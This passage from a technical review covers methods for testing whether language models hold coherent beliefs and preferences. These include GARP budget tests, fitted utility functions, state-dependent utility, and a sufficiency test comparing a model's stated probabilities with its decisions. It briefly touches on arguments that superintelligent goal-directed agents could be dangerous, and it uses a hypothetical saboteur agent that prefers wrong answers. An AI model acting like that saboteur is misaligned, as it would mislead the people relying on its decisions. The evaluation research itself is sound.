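A training penalty works best if small changes in the model's choices change the penalty only slightly. For budget choices, Andrews uses 1 minus the efficiency index as the penalty. For choices under uncertainty, he defines a similar index, E. The examiner compares two payoffs only if the larger one, multiplied by a fraction e, still exceeds the smaller. E is the largest e at which the choices pass. The agent in the example fails because of two comparisons, $5 against $2 and $2 against $1. At e = 0.5, half of $2 no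 longer exceeds $1, so that comparison drops out and the choices pass, making E 0.5. If the agent had bought $1.90 and $2 instead of $1 and $2, E would be 0.95, because the agent would have been close to buying equal amounts, which is consistent with any odds.

The efficiency index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if one basket costs exactly the whole budget at the prices for another. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this with probability one, provided the model always spends its whole budget. He also recommends giving the model one fixed role within each batch of problems, since a cautious pensioner and a venture capitalist need not choose alike. The wording should still vary, and any inconsistency in its choices between two descriptions of the same problem should count against the model.

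As with the tests of stated probabilities, a model can pass these tests without having informative beliefs. If it bought equal payoffs in every state regardless of prices, its choices would fit any belief that gave every state a nonzero probability.

In the August 2026 version of his paper, Andrews wrote that nobody appeared to have tested language models against this axiom or related conditions, and nobody seems to have published such a test since. Several studies come close. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests models' choices between gambles against four classic axioms of expected utility, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). According to Andrews, it found widespread violations, which diminished when models reasoned for longer. But the axioms apply to gambles with known probabilities, so testing them doesn't show whether a model has coherent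 beliefs of its own.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses a method that doesn't require knowing the agent's beliefs. He assumes that a model is more likely to choose options with higher expected utility, and estimates a number, α, for how strongly its choices follow expected utility. An α of zero means the model chooses at random, and larger values mean it comes closer to always maximising expected utility. He tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and bets on urns, and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. He detected a structured effect of temperature on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. Because the method assumes a particular formula for choice, a low α could mean that the model is inconsistent or that the formula is wrong. An axiom test avoids that ambiguity, but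 it makes no allowance for occasional random errors.

### Budget choices by language models

GARP, by contrast, has been used to test language models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, sharing with others and food. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the risk problem in which the model divides 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, and one account, picked at random, pays out. The exchange rates change over 25 rounds. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas. Human subjects scored lower. The model's scores changed little when it was run at a different temperature or given a different age or gender, but they did change with the wording of the choice.

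A simple rule can score that high, which makes the result less impressive. An agent that spends half its budget on each good, whatever the prices, scores exactly 1, because this rule maximises the product of the two quantities. Chen and colleagues also tested only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and Andrews expects richer problems to be harder to pass. In the risk problem, they fixed the chance of each account paying out at 50%, so the scores don't measure whether the model's own beliefs are coherent.

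Models did much worse on moral questions. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models in October 2024 how far they agreed with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, the model had to choose from a restricted menu of answer sets, which served as a budget. Since the models did not satisfy GARP exactly, Seror compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 simulated sets of random choices. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of the simulations, and the other 32 were not. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed this test, so a few models probably did have some stable pattern. But one of the seven was a version of Llama with only about a billion parameters. In one reply, Mistral Medium described its answer as "just a random selection".

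Andrews also reports a 2025 study by Wen in which models complied with GARP substantially less when they were assigned a profession, such as economist or biotechnology expert. A profession might well change what a model prefers, but GARP allows any preferences that don't contradict one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* raises the more basic difficulty that the theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets, while in many tests on models the prompt only stands in for the budget. It's not obvious that the answers to many separate prompts are the choices of one agent.

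More recent work allows for randomness. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) tests whether a model chooses as if it drew a utility function at random each time, always from the same distribution, and then picked the best option. This standard is generous but testable. For example, adding a product to a menu can never make such an agent choose an existing product more often. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose from menus drawn from a set of 18 Apple Watches, and both departed from the standard. On a measure where zero is a perfect fit, the 95% confidence interval was 11.9 to 14.8 for GPT-6 Luna and 5.5 to 9.0 for DeepSeek. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points to one possible source of such failures. It finds that models can be coherent about the economic content of a choice without being stable when economically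 irrelevant features change.

### Fitting a utility function directly

Other researchers skip the axioms and estimate a utility function from many pairwise choices. The best-known example is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They drew up 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the following formula fitted the choices as well as possible:

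P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew larger. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of groups of three outcomes, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow, and that developers should examine and control them. Andrews notes that the large models also behaved broadly in line with expected utility, but that the researchers did not test whether one belief function and one utility function together explain the models' choices.

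Critics have disputed how much these utilities mean. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiments, rankings fitted by the same method did not motivate better work. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) questioned whether the choices are coherent. They took outcomes from the original list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which made a ladder of seven. To give an invented example, a ladder might run from a rare bird surviving in one reserve to its recovery across a continent. After screening, they kept 100 ladders and compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each.

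A coherent model should never choose a stronger version less often than a weaker one over the same alternative. Suppose a model prefers the bird's recovery in two countries to recovery in one. If it chooses recovery in one country over a new law but chooses the law over recovery in two, its preferences form a cycle. Across 16 model set-ups, the choice rates rose or stayed level from the weakest version to the strongest in only 59.5% of comparisons on average. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the stronger one about 97% of the time, so they had understood which versions were stronger.

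Larger models were not reliably more coherent. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% of comparisons and the larger GPT-5.4 passed 58.6%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from 76.0% to 80.1% and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

However, the scoring heavily penalizes small errors. If a model chooses one version 10 times out of 20 and the next version 9 times, the whole ladder fails for that comparison. A base model had the lowest score, 10.1%, even though its choices followed the ladder closely overall. The researchers calculated its choice rates from token probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. A model can also pass while ignoring the ladder, because always rejecting every version counts as a pass. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat choice rates.

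Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures are not just random noise, because they cluster in certain subjects, with religion and personal freedom among the worst. But noise reverses a choice more easily when two options are close in value, so noise alone could produce some clustering. For about 95% of ladders, a version's position on the ladder helped to predict choices held back from the analysis. The models therefore seem to have broad preferences of the kind Mazeika and colleagues describe. The ladder results are stronger evidence against the claims that these preferences form a precise ranking or reliably become more coherent as models grow.

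## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from preferences

Echenique and Saito's axiom tests whether some belief explains an agent's bets, but it assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every state. Without that assumption, the same bets fit many different beliefs.

### One ranking of bets, many beliefs

Suppose two agents rank bets on whether a patient is well or ill. Agent A gives each state a probability of 1/2 but values a dollar twice as much if the patient turns out to be ill. Agent B gives illness a probability of 2/3 and values a dollar equally in both states. For a bet that pays x dollars if the patient is well and y dollars if he is ill, their expected utilities are

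Agent A: 1/2 × x + 1/2 × 2y = (x + 2y)/2

Agent B: 1/3 × x + 2/3 × y = (x + 2y)/3

Agent A's figure is always 1.5 times Agent B's, so the two agents rank every possible bet in the same order.

| Bet | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $20 if ill | 20 | 13.3 |
| $12 either way | 18 | 12 |
| $30 if well | 15 | 10 |

Many other beliefs would fit the same ranking of the bets. Expected utility multiplies each state's probability by the utilities in that state, so larger utilities can always offset a lower probability. An agent that was 99% sure the patient was well would rank the bets the same way if it valued a dollar 198 times as much when he was ill as when he was well. The bets rule out only beliefs that give one of the states a probability of zero.

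Watching an agent treat many patients doesn't separate its beliefs from its preferences. Suppose one medical model doubles the true odds of disease for every patient. Another uses the true odds but doubles all of the first model's utilities when the patient is ill. The two will make the same decision about every patient, whatever actions are available, so a developer could not tell from their decisions which one needed better forecasts.

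### Aumann's letter to Savage

Agent A's utility function is state-dependent. In 1971 the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote to Leonard Savage about the trouble such functions cause for Savage's theory. He described a man who loves his wife. She is about to have a dangerous operation, and the man thinks she has an even chance of surviving. If he could win $100 by betting either on her survival or on a coin toss, he would probably bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him if she died.

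Suppose he thinks his wife has a 50% chance of surviving, and $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. On average, the money is worth 0.625 to him. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while a bet that pays $100 on a coin flip is worth 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125. A $100 lottery unrelated to the operation would need an 80% chance of winning to match the bet on her survival, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. An observer who ignored his feelings about his wife would therefore conclude that he thinks she has an 80% chance of surviving.

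Savage agreed that the problem was serious. His defence was to describe prizes so fully that their value no longer depends on the state, even if this means imagining impossible combinations. The man would then have to consider an outcome in which his wife dies and is nevertheless restored to him in good health.

Savage wanted prizes of constant value because they let him use an agent's choices to rank events by likelihood. If an agent would rather win a prize in the event of illness than in the event of health, Savage infers that it considers illness more likely. This works only if the agent's preference between two prizes doesn't depend on the state, and its preference between two events doesn't depend on the prize. An agent that would rather win cash in the event of health but a course of medicine in the event of illness has no single ranking of events. When both conditions hold, the rest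 of Savage's axioms make the ranking detailed enough to fix a numerical probability for every event.

But these conditions don't exclude Aumann's example. The man prefers more money to less whether or not his wife survives, and he would rather bet any sum on her survival than on her death. He satisfies all of Savage's axioms, yet the theorem assigns him a probability of 0.8 that she survives when his actual belief is 0.5. The theorem yields a single probability function only because it represents every agent as valuing each prize the same in every state. Andrews notes that Echenique and Saito also have a version of their test that allows state-dependent utility. This version can show that an agent's choices are consistent, but it can't identify the belief behind them, because the same choices would fit any other belief equally well with different utilities.

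### Beliefs without expected utility

The economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler showed in 1992 that an agent's choices can reveal a belief even if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. They called an agent *probabilistically sophisticated* if it assigns probabilities to events and judges each bet only by the resulting probabilities of its payoffs. The agent must also prefer bets that give a better chance of a better payoff, but it can otherwise have any attitude to risk.

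For example, suppose an agent values a chance p of winning $100 at 100 × p² dollars. It thinks illness and health are equally likely, so a $100 bet on either is worth $25 to it. An examiner who assumed that it maximises expected dollars would infer a probability of 0.25 for each, which is incoherent because the two should sum to 1. An examiner who looked only at which bet it preferred would find it indifferent and correctly infer that it considers the two equally likely. If a similar agent were indifferent between a $100 bet on illness and a wheel that pays $100 on 40% of spins, its probability for illness would be 0.4.

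Some choices fit no belief even by this looser standard. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. According to Andrews, *Sparks of Rationality* found this aversion to unknown odds in language models too, so some models may not be probabilistically sophisticated.

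Machina and Schmeidler still assume that a prize is worth the same in every state, so under their method the man in Aumann's letter would again seem to give his wife an 80% chance of surviving.

### A utility function for any behaviour

State-dependent utility makes it impossible to identify an agent's belief, but some choices still fail the tests. If utility can also depend on everything the agent has observed, nothing fails, because the utility function can simply reward whatever the agent did, as in the earlier example of patient records. With x for the agent's observations, θ for the true state and a(x) for the action the agent takes after observing x, that function is

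u(a, θ, x) = 1 if a = a(x), and 0 otherwise

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used this construction to argue that every agent looks like an expected utility maximiser. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards each twitch, and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" maximises one that rewards those choices. Neither is pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit them. Shah was responding to a common argument that superintelligent agents would be dangerous. According to that argument, such an agent would avoid any inconsistency that people could notice and exploit, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and expected utility maximisers are dangerous because they pursue goals relentlessly.

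The twitching robot is also a problem for inferring beliefs. Shah points out that such an agent could contain an accurate model of the world that has no effect on its actions, in which case observers could not infer what it knew from its behaviour.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about what coherence implies. One good reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes is that developers usually train them by rewarding results, and an agent that twitched or went in circles would score badly. But this reason depends on facts about training, while Shah's argument concerns what follows from coherence alone. He accepts that people may build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

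An examiner has to restrict the utility function to get a test that an agent can fail. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose asking whether an agent's behaviour would be nearly optimal for a reward that depends on only a few states. In simulated environments with ten states, agents that scored as more goal-directed tended to stay put less often and reach more states. Yamin and colleagues exclude the patient's record from the utility function. They acknowledge that no observation could distinguish an agent with beliefs about disease from one whose preferences about records happen to track disease, so they count any information about the disease that shows up in the agent's decisions as part of its belief.

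### Agents that may be irrational

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns that reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer must infer both R and p from the behaviour p(R).

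Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann give three simple explanations that are always available:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and its planner picks the most rewarding action. This is the same construction that Shah uses.
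- The agent wants to avoid doing what it does, and its planner picks the least rewarding action.

Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not identify the right one. The researchers measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three above need little more than that, so they are among the simplest possible. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, since it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. The researchers support this last claim with informal arguments rather than a proof, and the results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

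Preferring the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish an agent's real goals from their opposites. If a planner and a reward explain some behaviour, so do the negated reward and a planner that minimises it, and this second pair takes only a few more symbols to describe.

A similar reversal is possible with beliefs. Suppose a doctor wants to get diagnoses right, considers both kinds of error equally bad, and gives a patient a 0.7 probability of having a disease. She diagnoses the disease. A saboteur who wants to get diagnoses wrong and gives the same patient a 0.3 probability also diagnoses the disease, because he expects that diagnosis to be wrong with probability 0.7. If his probability is always one minus hers, the two will make the same decision for every patient.

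Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. But observers can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone, and those that work for people may not work for a language model.

If the examiner does know the agent's utility function, the agent's behaviour can reveal much about its beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a relevant theorem by Richens and Everitt. Suppose patients have one of two hidden types, and an agent that cares only about cures must choose between two treatments. The examiner varies the share of type-1 patients, tells the agent the share, and notes when it switches treatment. If the agent thinks treatment A cures 90% of type-1 patients and 30% of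 type-2 patients, and treatment B cures half of each, it will switch when the share is one third. The switching point gives the examiner an equation for the agent's estimates, and further experiments give more. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that always responds optimally reveals its whole causal model of whatever affects its utility.

The switching point is much less informative when the utility function is unknown. An agent that believed treatment A's cure rates were 80% and 20% would also switch at one third if it disliked treatment B's side effects as much as a 10-percentage-point drop in the cure rate.

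### Recording the true state

The saboteur and the doctor make identical choices, but his beliefs are wrong and hers may be right. An examiner who records which patients are actually ill can therefore rule him out by assuming that the agent's beliefs are accurate. In 2015 the economists Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin published a test based on this kind of data, called *no improving action switches*. It requires that if the examiner takes all the cases in which the agent chose one action and replaces that action with another, the agent's average utility does not rise. For every action a that the agent takes and every alternative b,

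Σθ P(a, θ) × [u(a, θ) − u(b, θ)] ≥ 0

where P(a, θ) is the share of cases in which the agent chose a and the true state was θ. If the agent fails, it has missed an improvement that would have required no new information about the patients. If it passes, some information about the state, correctly interpreted, would make its choices optimal.

Suppose an agent sees 100 patients and has to diagnose the disease or rule it out in each case.

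| Decision | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 30 | 20 |
| Rule out | 10 | 40 |

If a missed disease has a utility of −20 and a false alarm −4, the agent fails, because diagnosing the 50 patients it ruled out would avoid ten missed diseases, a gain of 200, and cause 40 false alarms, a loss of 160. If both errors have a utility of −10, it passes, because diagnosing the patients it ruled out, or ruling out the patients it diagnosed, would cause more errors than it prevented. In general, the agent passes if it treats a missed disease as between two thirds and four times as bad as a false alarm.

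But when the utility function is unknown, an agent always passes a test consisting of a single problem with two actions, because some utility function fits its choices. If the disease is more common among the patients the agent diagnoses than among those it rules out, the examiner can suppose that the agent weighs the two kinds of error so that diagnosis is worthwhile only above some risk between the two rates. If the disease is more common among those it rules out, the examiner can suppose that the agent has accurate beliefs but prefers wrong answers, as the saboteur does. If the rates are equal, the agent may be indifferent between the two actions at that rate.

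Testing the agent's beliefs can become possible again if it faces several decision problems with the same utility function. Suppose the agent works in two clinics and doesn't care which clinic a patient attends.

| Clinic | Disease rate among those it diagnoses | Disease rate among those it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| North | 30% | 10% |
| South | 80% | 50% |

The agent's choices in the north clinic make sense only if diagnosis becomes worthwhile at a risk between 10% and 30%. In the south clinic, the threshold must be between 50% and 80%. No single threshold fits both. A preference for wrong answers wouldn't explain the choices either, because in both clinics the disease is more common among the patients the agent diagnoses. Unless the agent is always indifferent, either its beliefs are inaccurate or it cares about the clinic after all.

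### Bail judges in New York

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, turned this idea into a test for decisions made outside the laboratory and applied it to New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges are supposed to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge who releases many high-risk defendants might be bad at predicting, consider detention especially harmful, or learn things in the courtroom that the records leave out.

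Rambachan proves that if every characteristic of a defendant can affect the judge's utility, any pattern of release decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs. To make accuracy testable, he assumes that some recorded characteristics affect only the judge's prediction. For instance, a judge might be more lenient towards young defendants, but a record of missed court dates would matter to her only as evidence about whether the defendant will appear. He does not restrict what private information the judge may have.

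An accurate judge should release defendants below some level of risk and detain those above it, within a group whose characteristics matter equally to her. The test looks for reversals, in which defendants she released failed to appear in court more often than those she detained would have.

Nobody knows whether detained defendants would have appeared. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random within each courtroom and shift, and Rambachan uses this to put an upper limit on the detained defendants' risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict judge releases 60% of a group, and 10% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. A lenient judge with similar defendants releases 90%, and 18% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. Even if all of the 10% whom the lenient judge detained would have failed to appear, the rate for the whole group is at most 28%.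 The defendants the strict judge released account for 10 percentage points of that, so those she detained account for at most 18. Since they make up 40% of the group, at most 45% of them would have failed to appear. If she released other defendants of the same race and age who failed to appear 50% of the time, she made a systematic mistake, provided that only race and age affect her utility.

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) used a main sample of 569,265 cases from November 2008 to November 2013. They tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who each handled at least 5,000 and together handled 243,118. They used the other judges' cases to train a statistical model of the risk of failing to appear, and sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. They then ran the test under different assumptions about which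 defendant characteristics could affect a judge's utility: none, race alone, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony.

At least 20% of the 25 judges failed, and this finding held under a range of assumptions. The true share could be higher, because a judge's mistakes can be too small or irregular to produce a clear reversal. The judges who failed tended to treat defendants with high and low predicted risk too much alike.

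These failures could still reflect preferences that the assumptions exclude. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but the data don't record. If a family situation makes defendants more likely to miss court and also makes the judge more reluctant to detain them, she could seem to misjudge their risk when she is actually being lenient.

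### Why ask for a probability as well

Even when the true states are known, these tests require the agent's beliefs to be accurate, and coherent beliefs can be wrong. The agent in the two clinics might overestimate the risk at the north clinic. Suppose it assigns a disease probability of about 0.7 to the patients it diagnoses there and 0.4 to those it rules out, while its probabilities at the south clinic are accurate. Then a single threshold of 0.6 explains all its decisions. We can't tell from its choices and the true diagnoses whether it has these beliefs or cares more about missing a disease in the north.

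If the examiner also asks for the agent's probabilities, the agent might state 0.7 for the north clinic patients it diagnoses. Mistaken beliefs would then explain its decisions, even if it values all patients the same way. If it instead states the accurate figure of 0.3, but rules out southern patients at 0.5, no utility function that ignores the clinic will explain its choices unless the agent is always indifferent. In either case, the agent may not be reporting its real beliefs, but the examiner now has a specific belief to test against its choices and no longer has to assume that the belief is accurate.

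## Does the stated probability contain everything the choice relies on?

If an agent gives hundreds of patients the same probability of being ill, but those it diagnoses are ill much more often than those it rules out, its decisions rely on something its stated probabilities leave out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a test in a study first circulated as *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* and later retitled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.

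### Three records for each patient

For each patient description x, the researchers record the stated probability p, the action a and the true state θ, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. They ask the model for the probability and the action in separate conversations, and they never give it the true state.

The descriptions come from four medical tasks. Two use data on real people, one from hospital records that pair electrocardiograms with heart ultrasounds and the other from a large US telephone survey that asks about diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying in young children, use probability models that a pediatrician built. In the heart and diabetes data, the researchers kept a combination of characteristics only if at least 100 people shared it, so they could estimate the true risk reliably. They also spread the heart cases roughly evenly from low risk to high,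 because if nearly all the patients had the same risk, a decision could reveal little about who was ill, whatever information the agent was using.

Unlike a search for Dutch books, this test needs the true states, even though it doesn't score the agent's accuracy.

### Agents that choose with some randomness

An agent that always maximised expected utility would make the same decision whenever it held the same belief, except in a tie. Language models often vary from one conversation to the next, so Yamin and colleagues test for a broader class of agent, the *perturbed utility maximiser*. Such an agent has a probability λₐ of taking each action a, and these choice probabilities maximise

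Σₐ λₐ × EU(a) − C(λ)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a under the agent's belief, and C is a strictly convex cost. Strict convexity means that a blend of two different sets of choice probabilities costs less than the two cost on average. The first term favours always taking the best action, while the cost usually favours spreading the choices out. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) traces this framework to work by McFadden and Fosgerau in 2012 and by Fudenberg and colleagues in 2015. The agent doesn't have to carry out this calculation. It only has to choose with the frequencies that the formula gives.

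Several familiar models of choice are special cases. One is the *softmax* rule, which economists call the logit model. If the cost is τ Σₐ λₐ ln λₐ, the best choice probabilities are proportional to exp(EU(a)/τ), where τ sets how random the choices are. *Perturbed utility stochastic traffic assignment* (2023), which applies the framework to drivers choosing routes, describes softmax as the case in which the cost comes from Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

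If the penalty is instead τ Σₐ λₐ ln(λₐ/dₐ), it discourages the agent from straying from a default policy that takes each action a with probability dₐ. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to dₐ exp(EU(a)/τ). Developers often train language models with a penalty of this kind to keep them close to an earlier version of themselves.

The first agent in the opening example had a belief of 0.4, which gave diagnosing an expected utility of −2.4, ruling out −8 and deferring −3. With these costs, it would choose as follows:

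| Cost | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | Over 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 64% | Under 1% | 35% |
| Default of deferring 80% of the time and taking each other action 10%, τ = 1 | 19% | Under 1% | 81% |

The class also covers most *random utility* models, which the first draft of the medical study used. In these models, the agent adds a random bonus to each action's expected utility and takes the action with the highest total. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) cites a 2002 result by Hofbauer and Sandholm that, for a fixed set of options and sufficiently regular bonuses, the choice probabilities are those of some perturbed utility maximiser.

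The randomness must work the same way for every patient. An agent that became more erratic when it read a complicated record would fall outside the class, because its cost would depend on the record as well as the choice probabilities.

### Keeping the evidence out of the utility function

The utility u(a, θ) may depend on the action a and the state θ but not on the patient's description, because otherwise any behaviour would fit some utility function. Rambachan lets some of a defendant's characteristics affect a judge's utility, but Yamin and colleagues exclude the whole description.

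A reasonable agent could break this rule. A doctor might think it worse to miss a disease in a 30-year-old than in an 80-year-old, because the younger patient has more years of life to lose. An examiner can allow for this by comparing only patients of similar age, for whom the doctor's utility function is roughly the same. But the examiner can't assume that every characteristic affects the utility function, because then no two patients with different descriptions could be compared.

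### Deriving the test

Suppose the agent reads a description x and forms a belief b. Because utility depends only on the action and the state, b determines the expected utility of every action. Because the cost is strictly convex, these expected utilities and the cost determine a single best set of choice probabilities. Let qₐ(b) be the resulting probability of action a.

The agent then acts without seeing the true state. For any particular patient,

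Pr(a | x, θ) = qₐ(b)

Now consider all the patients about whom the agent holds the same belief b. Their descriptions may differ, but the agent takes action a with probability qₐ(b) for each of them, whether they are ill or healthy. Therefore

Pr(a | b, θ = 1) = Pr(a | b, θ = 0) = qₐ(b)

For a given belief, knowing whether a patient is ill doesn't help to predict the action. Independence is symmetric, so knowing the action doesn't help to predict whether the patient is ill:

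Pr(θ = 1 | b, a) = Pr(θ = 1 | b)

Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs?* puts the same idea into words: an agent's belief should summarise all the information it has about the unknown fact. If the stated probability p is the agent's belief, both equations must hold with p in place of b. The *sufficiency test* checks whether they do.

The utility function affects how often the agent takes each action, but the derivation uses only the fact that the agent's choice probabilities are the same whenever its belief about the patient is the same. The result therefore holds for every utility function of the allowed kind and every such cost, even if the belief is inaccurate.

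The result also covers agents that don't maximise expected utility in the usual sense. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed *prospect theory* to describe how people depart from it. In their theory, people distort probabilities, for instance by giving small ones too much weight, and they judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with losses counting more. Yamin and colleagues write the value of an action to such an agent as

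V(a) = Σθ ωθ(b) × φ(u(a, θ) − rₐ)

where ω distorts the belief, φ converts gains and losses into value, and rₐ is the reference point for action a. An agent that treats a 10% risk as if it were 20% does so for every patient to whom it gives a 10% risk, ill or healthy. The belief still determines the choice probabilities, so the two equations still hold. An examiner can't blame a failure on the agent's attitude to risk unless that attitude changes with the patient's description.

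### Two groups with the same stated probability

Suppose a clinic sees two equally common groups of patients. The disease affects 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. An agent gives every patient a 0.3 probability of having the disease but diagnoses only those in the second group.

| Group | Patients | Patients with the disease | Stated probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 0.3 | Rule out |
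| Second | 100 | 50 | 0.3 | Diagnose |

We can measure how much the action reveals by how much it helps a forecaster who must give each patient a probability of disease and is scored by squared error. If she knows only the agent's stated probability, her best forecast is 0.3 for everyone, and her average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If she also knows the action, she should forecast 0.1 for patients in whom the agent rules out the disease and 0.5 for those it diagnoses. Her average squared error is then 0.09 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, or 0.17 overall, which is 19% lower than without the action.

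No utility function explains these decisions if 0.3 is the agent's belief about every patient. The agent would diagnose both groups if it thought missing the disease was terrible, and neither if it cared mainly about false alarms. If it chose with some randomness, it would diagnose both groups equally often.

An exact maximiser of expected utility could still choose differently for different patient groups at a stated probability of 0.3 if it were indifferent between diagnosing and ruling out, and used the group to break the tie. Yamin and colleagues' definition excludes this, because a strictly convex cost leaves only one best set of choice probabilities even when two actions are equally good. The exclusion makes little practical difference. An agent that isn't always indifferent between two actions can be indifferent at only one probability, so tie-breaking couldn't explain the same pattern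 at several stated probabilities.

A utility that depended on the group would also easily explain the decisions. The agent might really believe that everyone has a 30% risk, but think it much worse to miss the disease in the second group. This agent fails the test even though its report is honest. A more natural explanation is that the agent can tell the groups apart, but its stated probability leaves out the difference. An agent with beliefs of 0.1 and 0.5 would make these decisions if it diagnosed patients whose risk was above, say, 0.3.

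Recalibrating the stated probabilities wouldn't help, because any formula that converted 0.3 into some other number would convert it for both groups.

An agent can fail the test even if it uses its hidden information badly. If the agent above diagnosed the first group and ruled out the second, its decisions would be much worse, but they would reveal just as much about who was ill. However, the test detects only information that bears on the disease. Suppose an agent states 0.3 for everyone and diagnoses only people whose surnames begin with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. If surnames are unrelated to the disease, its diagnoses reveal nothing about who is ill, so it passes, even though a belief of 0.3 doesn't explain why it treats the two sets of patients differently.

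### Measuring how far an agent fails

Yamin and colleagues use two measures. The first is *conditional mutual information*, which is the average amount that knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state once the stated probability is known:

I(a; θ | p) = H(θ | p) − H(θ | p, a)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no fact with probability r, it is −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r), in nats. In the clinic, the uncertainty about a patient is 0.611 nats before the forecaster learns the action. Afterwards it is 0.325 nats for a patient the agent rules out and 0.693 for one it diagnoses, which average 0.509. The conditional mutual information is the difference between 0.611 and 0.509, about 0.10 nats, or a sixth of the original uncertainty.

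This quantity is zero if the agent satisfies the sufficiency condition and positive otherwise, whatever form the violation takes. It is harder to estimate than in the clinic, because a real agent states many different probabilities and few patients may share the same one. The researchers estimate it by comparing each case with its nearest neighbours in the data, then check whether a 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

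The second measure is the gain in prediction from knowing the true state. In the first draft, the researchers trained one statistical model to predict the agent's action from its stated probability alone, and another to predict it from both the stated probability and the true state. They compared the two models on cases held back from training. If the agent satisfies the condition, the second model should do no better than the first.

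They scored these predictions by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the agent took. In the clinic, a model that knows only the stated probability gives diagnosis a 50% chance. A model that also knows whether the patient is ill can use the agent's diagnosis rates, which are 83% for ill patients and 36% for healthy ones. This lowers the log loss by 15%, from 0.693 to 0.591. The forecaster's squared error fell by 19% on the same data, so percentages from different scoring methods aren't directly comparable.

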